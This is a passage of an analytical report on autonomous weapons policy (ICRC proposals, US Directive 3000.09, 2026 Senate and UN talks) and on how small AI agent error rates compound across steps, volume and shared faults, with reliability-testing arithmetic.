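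The ICRC would also limit the duration, area and scale of the permitted attacks, confine them to places without civilians and require that a person be able to intervene. These restrictions are a form of containment, like the limits banks place on trading algorithms.

The line between people and objects does not follow neatly from the argument about dignity. Tanks and warships have crews, and an autonomous weapon that sinks a warship may kill hundreds of people without anyone choosing them individually. The line makes more sense as a way to prevent errors, because a sensor can recognise a tank more reliably than a soldier who is trying to surrender. In practice, even the best-known categorical position therefore rests partly on a judgement about how often machines would be wrong. The line also has a precedent in the 1997 treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines.

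### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons, number 3000.09, takes a different approach. It does not ban weapons that select human targets, but sets conditions for developing and using them:

- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an adversary that adapts and uses countermeasures. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that it will work as expected.
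- The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or seek further input from the operator.
- Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

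Some weapons are exempt from the senior review. These include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other objects. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

None of this requires a human in the loop. A commander might exercise judgement by deciding where and when to activate a weapon, then let it choose its targets. "Appropriate" has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, the US mission to the UN said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. That is reasonable for a policy that covers everything from missile defences to drones, but it makes it hard for outsiders to show that a weapon violates the rule.

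The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons raises a similar difficulty. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at such a formation 20 minutes after an aircraft spotted it, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks, and who would be responsible if they attacked something else.

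The directive acknowledges that some errors are acceptable. Its glossary explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by never attacking. The directive also makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work to establish minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it does not give any. The Pentagon thus requires human judgement while tolerating some error, and leaves senior officials to decide how much to tolerate for each weapon.

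### The rewrite of the directive and the defence bill

The updated directive was due on 3 September under President Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June 2026. By early December, the Pentagon had apparently not announced it, and the 2023 text was still the latest public version.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has continued to expand its use of autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, called for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI but, according to NDTV, did not supply them.

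Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, questioned the speed of the rewrite. In a letter of 12 June (Senator Gallego's office, 2026), he put six questions to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and requested answers within two weeks. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host US forces, and whether the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare group had dedicated staff to prevent civilian harm. He did not ask what error rate the Pentagon would accept. He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied soldiers or civilians so that the host country would expel US forces. If so, one error could lead to the loss of a military base, and an enemy would have a reason to cause that error at the worst possible time.

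Congress has considered putting some of these rules into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the versions of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that two committees approved in June:

| | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Requires "appropriate levels", and specifies supervision, a way to intervene and manual control | Tells the Pentagon to update its directive, taking many of the same issues into account |
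| Review and testing | Writes the existing senior review into law and adds testing criteria | Leaves more to the Pentagon |
| Records | Requires records of how weapons select targets, and a database of failures and near misses | Less specific |

The Senate database could be the most useful of these provisions for measuring error rates. The public cannot currently calculate how often autonomous weapons fail, because there is no public count of failures. To calculate a failure rate, the database would also need to record how often forces used the weapons. Liang notes that the Pentagon's operational testing office, which would have to ensure that the weapons worked as expected, faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

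The Senate version's one categorical rule would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, however accurate the system was. It would not prohibit using AI to choose nuclear targets, although Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed that prohibition in a separate bill.

People who reject the argument about dignity could still support the nuclear rule. A mistaken launch might kill millions of people and could start a war that killed many more, so the tolerable error rate would be extremely low. Engineers can test the switches and detonators in a warhead separately and calculate the chance of an accidental explosion. They have no comparable way to calculate how often an AI system would mistake a false alarm for an attack, and they have too few real alarms to learn from. In July, Liang was unsure whether the Senate committee's rules would become law.

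### The UN talks of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). The report set out elements for a possible agreement.

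An earlier draft of those elements, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), would ban attacks on civilians by autonomous weapons and require "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The ICRC welcomed the July 2026 draft, which included a ban on using weapons whose effects the user could not anticipate and limit. That draft also required target-selection functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable", without specifying how reliable they must be. But the ICRC objected that the draft did not prohibit weapons that target people and no longer restricted autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature.

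Even governments that accept the term "human judgement" disagree about its meaning. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that, in its understanding, the references to judgement and control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. A government with this view could sign an agreement on human judgement without changing how it uses its weapons.

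The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do next. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The United States instead proposed five years of discussions on optional guidelines, according to KIOS. The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a proposal.

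The members reached a compromise early on 21 November. The experts will have two years to draw up an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. In October, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations.

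Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as was done with landmines. This would avoid the consensus rule, but the treaty would not bind countries that refused to join. The United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules, though a treaty might still influence them. The United States never ratified the landmine treaty, but WGCU reports that it gradually stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpiles.

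### Whether the argument extends to grids and banks

The ICRC and the campaign groups make their case about weapons, but parts of it could apply to other agents.

The argument about dignity applies least to power grids. An agent that wrongly disconnects a hospital may cause deaths, but it does not select people to kill. The argument is stronger when power runs short during a heatwave and an agent chooses which districts to cut off, using data that show some residents depend on medical equipment. Even then, people can make the moral judgement beforehand by deciding which customers the agent must protect. Utilities already make such plans for emergencies.

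European Union data protection law applies a limited version of the requirement for human judgement to banking. However accurate the system is, the law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, which can include refusing a loan. It allows exceptions, for example if the customer consents, but then usually entitles the customer to have a person review the decision. Such a review can lead the bank to reverse a wrongful refusal, but it could not undo a killing.

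Responsibility is also easier to assign in banks and utilities. A court can order a company to pay compensation without proof that anyone intended the harm, and regulators can fine a firm for poor controls, as they did with Knight Capital and Citigroup. The victim of an agent's mistake may therefore have a remedy even if nobody committed a crime.

Unpredictability is a concern well beyond weapons. A utility that does not know what an agent might do to the grid is in a similar position to a commander who does not know what a weapon might attack. Both can limit where the system operates, for how long and how much it can do. The utility also has relays, which can protect a line whatever the agent decides. A weapon that attacks people cannot have an equally simple independent check, because no sensor can measure whether a person is a lawful target.

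## How small error rates grow with steps, volume and shared faults

An error rate measured on one action can be a poor guide to how much harm an agent will do. Some tasks fail unless every step is right, and an agent that acts millions of times will eventually make even rare errors. Copies of one agent can also share a flaw and all fail at once.

### Errors over a chain of steps

Suppose an agent restores power after an outage through 100 switching operations, and one wrong operation spoils the restoration. If the agent gets each step wrong with probability p, it gets each step right with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, meaning that an error at one step does not change the chance of an error at another, these probabilities multiply:

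chance of completing n steps without an error = (1 − p)^n

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets each of the 100 steps right 99% of the time would fail to restore the power in nearly two attempts out of three. To have a 99% chance of completing all the steps, it would need to get each one right about 99.99% of the time. Dividing the acceptable 1% chance of failure by 100 steps gives roughly the same result, an error rate of 0.01% per step. Aircraft designers divide their allowance for catastrophic failures in much the same way.

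### The length of task that agents can finish

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced an agent's "time horizon", the length of task it is predicted to complete with a given probability. The agent usually works several times faster than a person.

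Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, noticed that METR's results looked like radioactive decay. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. The 50% horizon, h, is then the agent's half-life, and its chance of finishing a task of length t is:

chance of success = (1/2)^(t ÷ h)

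This is the step formula with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks. The model also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth.

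METR's measurements fall somewhat short of the first prediction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% ones. They had too few tasks to measure success rates as high as 95%.

Horizons have grown quickly since then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, with an 80% horizon of about four hours.

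METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, even though METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has used a different index to estimate that the strongest available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

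The exact time horizons also depend on METR's estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in these estimates could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the rate of growth hardly changed.

Ordinary work is less tidy than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates from company data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests.

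### Predicting very high success rates

A utility or an army would want far more than 80% success, but nobody has measured horizons at 99%. METR explains that measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Estimating a 99% horizon therefore means extending a curve beyond the data, and several curves fit the data about equally well.

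*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes an alternative to the half-life that treats each task as a contest between the agent and the task, as chess ratings do with two players. In its simplest form, the chance of success is h ÷ (h + t). Another alternative is the Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts whose failure rate changes with age. Its extra parameter, k, is below 1 if the failure rate falls over time and above 1 if it rises. The researcher Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data and found that k was around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

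For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the three curves give very different answers:

| Curve | 80% success | 99% success | 99.9% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Contest between agent and task | 3 hours | 7 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

An agent that can often do a day and a half of a programmer's work may therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person a few minutes, or less than one minute, which is too wide a range to base a safety case on.

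### Whether failures become rarer as a task goes on

Hamilton's result persuaded Ord to abandon the half-life model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he concluded that agents probably become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. If so, the step formula overstates the risk of long tasks and understates the risk of short ones.

OpenAI's figures for its own research show a similar pattern. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the failure rate had been constant, doubling the task length would have cut the success rate from 46% to about 21%.

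But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce this pattern even if the failure rate never changes within a task. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 30% chance for each hour of a hard one, and half the tasks are easy and half are hard. It will complete 60% of one-hour tasks, 45% of two-hour tasks and 38% of three-hour tasks. The failure rate appears to fall from 40% in the first hour to 25% in the second and 16% in the third, because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks by then. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

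In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that a curve of success against task length cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Zhao then used METR's repeated runs to check whether the rate rises or falls during a task. If the rate is constant, an agent is as likely to complete two one-hour tasks as one two-hour task of the same difficulty per hour. If the rate falls during a task, the agent should be more likely to complete the two-hour task, because it is less likely to fail in the second hour than in the first hour of a new task. If the rate rises, the agent should be less likely to complete the two-hour task.

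No model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. METR's older data suggested a rising rate for five leading models. In the newer data, the result depended on whether METR had timed people doing the tasks or estimated how long they would need.

Zhao assumed that repeated runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is taken into account, but the data cannot confirm this. A task's difficulty for an agent may also grow faster than the time a person needs to complete it, which would look the same as a failure rate that rises during the task. To settle the question, researchers would need to test agents on the same task at several lengths. Until they do, operators have no good reason to assume that an agent becomes safer after working well for an hour.

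Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks lasting two to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, but that difficulty rose steadily with length beyond that. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

### Errors that an agent repairs or repeats

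The step formula is too pessimistic if the agent can notice and undo its mistakes. If it is wrong at 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors in time, only 0.1% of steps remain wrong, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. A programming agent can often do this by running a test and correcting the code. But noticing a mistake does not undo the harm if the agent has already disconnected a hospital or fired a missile.

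The formula can also be too optimistic. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists compounding errors among the features that set agents apart from older systems, but does not measure the compounding. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured it in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

One experiment tested how well language models carry out a plan, without testing whether they could devise one. Each model received a list of words with a number for each word. On every turn, the model was given one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge, and nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly. Their accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, though larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones.

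To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even when the record contained no errors, so length alone reduced it somewhat. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Seeing their own mistakes made the models more likely to make new ones, and making the models larger did not fix this.

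Models trained to reason at length before answering largely avoided the problem. They could also do far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432, while large models that answered without reasoning first completed only a few. These are all 2025 models, and the task was adding numbers, which is much simpler than running a control room.

If a single error ruins a task, later errors cannot lower its chance of success, but they can add to the harm. For example, an agent that opens the wrong switch, misreads the result and opens four more disconnects five lines instead of one. Stopping at the first sign of trouble, or handing over to a fresh copy of the agent without the faulty record, may therefore limit the damage even if the task still fails.

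### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs. The player must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1), and MAKER made all of them correctly.

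It used a small and inexpensive language model, GPT-4.1 mini, in three ways:

- Each call to the model covered one move. The model received the current position, the strategy and the previous move, but no long record that might contain errors.
- MAKER discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model had become confused.
- It asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

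Most of the accuracy came from the voting. The model got roughly 0.2% of individual moves wrong, so on its own it would have made about 2,100 errors over the whole puzzle. With voting, a wrong move wins only if it gets three more votes than the right one. If errors are independent, the chance of this is about (0.002 ÷ 0.998)^3, or one in 124 million for each move. The chance of any error over a million moves is then less than 1%.

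The experiment shows that language models can carry out very long tasks even though they sometimes make mistakes. But few real tasks are as easy to check as this puzzle. The researchers supplied a strategy under which every position has exactly one correct next move, so MAKER could count identical answers as votes. The position was always fully known, and nothing changed during voting. A wrong answer had no effect unless it won the vote.

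Some grid work has a few of these features. A switching plan to isolate a line for maintenance is a list of definite operations that several agents could draft and compare before any switching begins. An emergency has almost none of these features, because measurements may be missing, several responses may be reasonable and the grid keeps changing while the agents vote. In an attack on a person, there may be no agreed correct answer.

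### Errors over a large number of actions

Many of an agent's actions do not depend on one another. If it makes a mistake in one card payment, the next payment can still be correct. METR makes the same distinction when it counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a task of 1,000 hours. The step formula does not give the share of such work that an agent gets right, which stays at 1 − p however much it does. What grows is the expected number of errors, n × p, and with it the chance of making at least one:

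chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For an agent that makes one error in a million actions, the results are:

| Actions | Expected errors | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000,000 | 5 | 99.3% |

At a million actions a day, this agent would almost certainly make an error within a working week. The operator of a system this busy should expect an error and plan for its consequences.

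At a fixed error rate, the expected number of errors rises in proportion to the number of actions, whether or not the errors are independent. Independence does affect the chance of at least one error. If errors cluster, more days pass without any, but the days with errors have more of them.

If agents are used more, a lower error rate may not reduce the total number of errors. OpenAI reports that its median researcher's daily spending on agents, at list prices, rose by 62% between September and October 2026. If the number of actions grew as fast, the error rate would have had to fall by 38% to keep the number of errors constant.

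The number of wrong actions in a single incident depends on how many an agent can take before someone stops it. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a system could do before it is stopped. If a person approves each shot, a faulty weapon may hit one wrong target before its operator stops approving. In the extreme case, an unsupervised weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Financial software can act even faster, as Knight Capital's faulty router showed. If an agent sends 50 wrong commands a second and an operator takes 40 seconds to stop it, it will have sent 2,000, which are in practice repetitions of one failure even though they are counted as separate errors.

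### Voting and shared faults

Engineers often protect against errors by installing several copies of a device and following the majority. Suppose three agents each make the wrong decision 1% of the time. The vote fails if at least two of them are wrong. With independent errors, the chance is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0298%, or about 0.03%

Voting has made errors more than 30 times rarer. Now suppose that a tenth of each agent's errors come from a fault that all three share, such as a wrong measurement or a gap in their training. Each agent is still wrong 1% of the time, but 0.1 percentage points of this now affect all three together. The remaining 0.9 points are independent. The vote fails whenever the shared fault appears, and otherwise when two independent errors coincide:

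0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³) = 0.124%, or about 0.12%

The failure rate is four times as high, although no individual agent has become less accurate. Adding more agents barely helps:

| Share of errors common to all | One agent | Vote of three | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| A tenth | 1% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| Half | 1% | 0.51% | 0.50% |

If voters share a tenth of their errors, adding voters cannot bring the rate below 0.1%. Beyond three voters, an operator would gain more from finding and removing shared faults than from adding more voters.

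Experience with ordinary software suggests that separately designed programs often share faults. Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same missile-defence program without consulting one another, then ran each version on a million test cases. The programs were individually very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than independent errors would explain. Some parts of the problem were harder, and different programmers made equivalent mistakes there.

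Language models have more in common than those students did, because their developers train them on much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked randomly among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors. Larger and more accurate models also shared more errors, even when their makers and designs differed.

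The 60% is the share of joint errors that were identical, so it cannot replace the "tenth" in the calculation above, which is the share of one model's errors that the others also make. But identical errors are especially harmful in a vote, because two of three agents making the same error give the wrong answer a majority. If their errors differ, no answer has a majority and the system can stop and call for help.

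Copies of a single model behave even more alike. In an example from METR, GPT-5 attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Voting among copies of GPT-5 could help with the mixed third, but not with the tasks it always fails, because no copy would give a correct answer. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, which Zhao cites, found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs across METR's data were unanimous, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

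Shared faults make it risky to use one AI agent to check another. A checker that misses a random half of the agent's errors still halves the number that get through. But if it misses only the errors that come from a misunderstanding it shares with the agent, the ones that remain are those nobody has noticed. A checker from another company is better than a copy of the agent, but a relay that measures current is better than either because it isn't trained on the text the agents have in common.

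Shared faults are particularly dangerous in weapons. Scharre warns that a fault in one weapon may be present in every weapon of that type, so many could fail at once and attack friendly forces. An enemy who discovered the fault could exploit it in every copy, but would have to deceive human soldiers one at a time.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Even components with low error rates can fail in large numbers in a cascade. The flash crash and the Iberian blackout described below show how automatic systems can cause a cascade while mostly following their instructions, though no AI agent caused either event.

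The staffs of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Share prices had already fallen that day because of worries about European debt.

1. At 2:32 p.m., a large investment firm began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used an algorithm that aimed to make up 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute, whatever the price.
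2. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. They soon began selling them again, largely to one another. In one period of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.
3. This trading raised the volume, so the firm's algorithm sold faster. It completed in about 20 minutes a sale that might otherwise have taken most of a day.
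4. Buyers withdrew. Many firms' systems paused automatically because prices had moved so far, which left even fewer buyers for individual shares.

The main share indexes fell a further 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values, some at a cent or $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. The futures stopped falling after the Chicago exchange's systems automatically paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

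Accounts of the cause still differ. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty in the United States to placing orders he did not intend to fulfil, and prosecutors said these had contributed to the crash. But the sequence of trades is well documented, and an error rate for each algorithm would have given little warning of the crash. The selling algorithm kept to its 9% target, and the pauses protected the firms that used them, though they made matters worse for everyone else. A test of any of these programs on its own would probably have found nothing wrong, because the danger came from treating volume as a sign of plenty of buyers when much of it was computers passing contracts back and forth.

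An AI agent might detect such a situation and slow down, which the selling algorithm could not do. But it might also react to the same signals as thousands of other agents. The outcome depends on how the agents behave together, so developers would have to test them together.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its expert panel's final report in 2026. The panel attributed the blackout to a combination of factors, including swings in power and voltage across the grid, weak voltage control, and generators that disconnected in quick succession.

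The voltage had been unstable during the morning. Shortly after noon, operators calmed the swings with steps that also tended to raise the voltage. Generators began disconnecting to avoid damage from the high voltage. Each disconnection raised it further, because power stations help hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less as their output fell and none once they had disconnected.

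After the first large loss, near Granada, roughly two gigawatts of generation disconnected in about 20 seconds. The whole system collapsed less than ten seconds later. No operator could have diagnosed the problem and responded in that time.

Disconnecting is often correct for a single plant, because high voltage can destroy equipment. But investigators found that some plants disconnected mistakenly, before the voltage on the main grid reached the level they were required to withstand. Correct and mistaken disconnections did the same damage to the grid as a whole, but a count of misoperations would include only the mistaken ones.

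The blackout also shows how shared behaviour can defeat a safety margin. The N-1 rule covers the loss of one element at a time, but plants with similar protection are likely to disconnect together when they are exposed to the same rising voltage. The same would apply to AI agents that ran many plants. If 1,000 agents each ran one plant, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of disconnecting it needlessly on a given day, independent errors would cause the grid to lose a plant about once every ten days, with little effect. If the agents were copies that all responded in the same way to one rare voltage pattern, each could have the same error rate, but the grid would lose all 1,000 plants at once about every 27 years.

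## How much testing it takes to show that failures are rare

Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent share a flaw that makes them all fail on the same day, on average one day in 10,000. An operator who tests all of them for a year has a 96% chance of never seeing the flaw. A test without failures therefore cannot rule out failures, but it limits how common they are likely to be.

### The rule of three

If an agent has an unknown chance p of failing in each of n independent trials, its chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n, as for a chain of steps. To find the highest plausible failure rate, a tester calculates the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

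1. (1 − p)^n = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If a test produces no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in 20 tests of that length would be free of failures. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have more than 30 cases.

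Dividing 3 by the required failure rate gives the number of trials:

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free trials | Time for one copy, if a trial is an hour of operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 342 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

Running 1,000 copies side by side would reduce the last figure to 342 years.

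These are minimums, because they assume the agent never fails during the test. After one failure, the tester needs about 4.7 ÷ p trials in total instead of 3 ÷ p, and after two failures about 6.3 ÷ p. An agent's failure rate also has to be far below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. An agent whose failure rate is a tenth of the limit will still fail at least once in about a quarter of tests with 3 ÷ p trials.

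The rule applies only to independent trials. The operator's 1,000 copies all fail together, so their 365,000 agent-days without a failure count as only 365 trials. This shows only that the failure rate is below about one in 120 a day, whereas independent trials would have shown a rate below about one in 120,000. Repeating the same task many times has a similar weakness if the agent nearly always gets the same result.

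Testers can also be too pessimistic when they combine bounds from separate tests. Suppose a task has ten steps, and an agent has passed 3,000 tests of each. The upper bound on each step's failure rate is one in 1,000, and adding the ten bounds gives one in 100 for the whole task. But if the ten rates added up to more than one in 1,000, the agent would probably have failed at least one of the 30,000 tests, so the correct bound for the task is one in 1,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining separate bounds compounds their pessimism.

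### Why direct testing cannot reach one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 set out the problem for software that controls aircraft and other dangerous equipment. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so to see a single failure, testers would have to run one copy for 1.14 million years on average, or 10,000 copies for 114 years.

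Programmers fix the faults they find, so a tester can try to predict a program's future reliability from its improvement so far. Butler and Finelli did this for six programs from an earlier experiment. In one, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

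They found an exception for a system that makes one decision a day, which could be tested to the same standard in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. Some AI agents also make few decisions, and an operator can run many copies at once, so computing time may not be the obstacle for them. But the test would require about 400 million realistic cases, and someone would have to know the right answer to each.

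Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief about the failure rate and update it with evidence. For an observer with no prior view, the chance that a system will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. An observer must already have seen a billion failure-free hours to expect an even chance of a billion more.

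Repairing a fault may introduce a worse one, so testers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired program. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing one of these would hardly improve the system.

At the target rate of one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of a single such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Aircraft makers therefore need the low rate, even though they cannot demonstrate it by testing the software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but recognises the same limit.

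### Test miles for self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from 2016, applied this reasoning to the claim that self-driving cars are safer than people. The times below are for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour:

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
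| Failure-free miles to show that the cars are no worse | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Miles to show that the cars are 20% better | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The first calculation is the rule of three. The second requires far more miles because the cars will have some accidents, and the tester has to distinguish two similar rates. If the cars' death rate were only 5% lower than that of human drivers, showing it would take 215 billion miles. This is a practical weakness of requiring only that a machine fail less often than people, because that standard is hardest to check where people already fail rarely and the machine is only slightly better.

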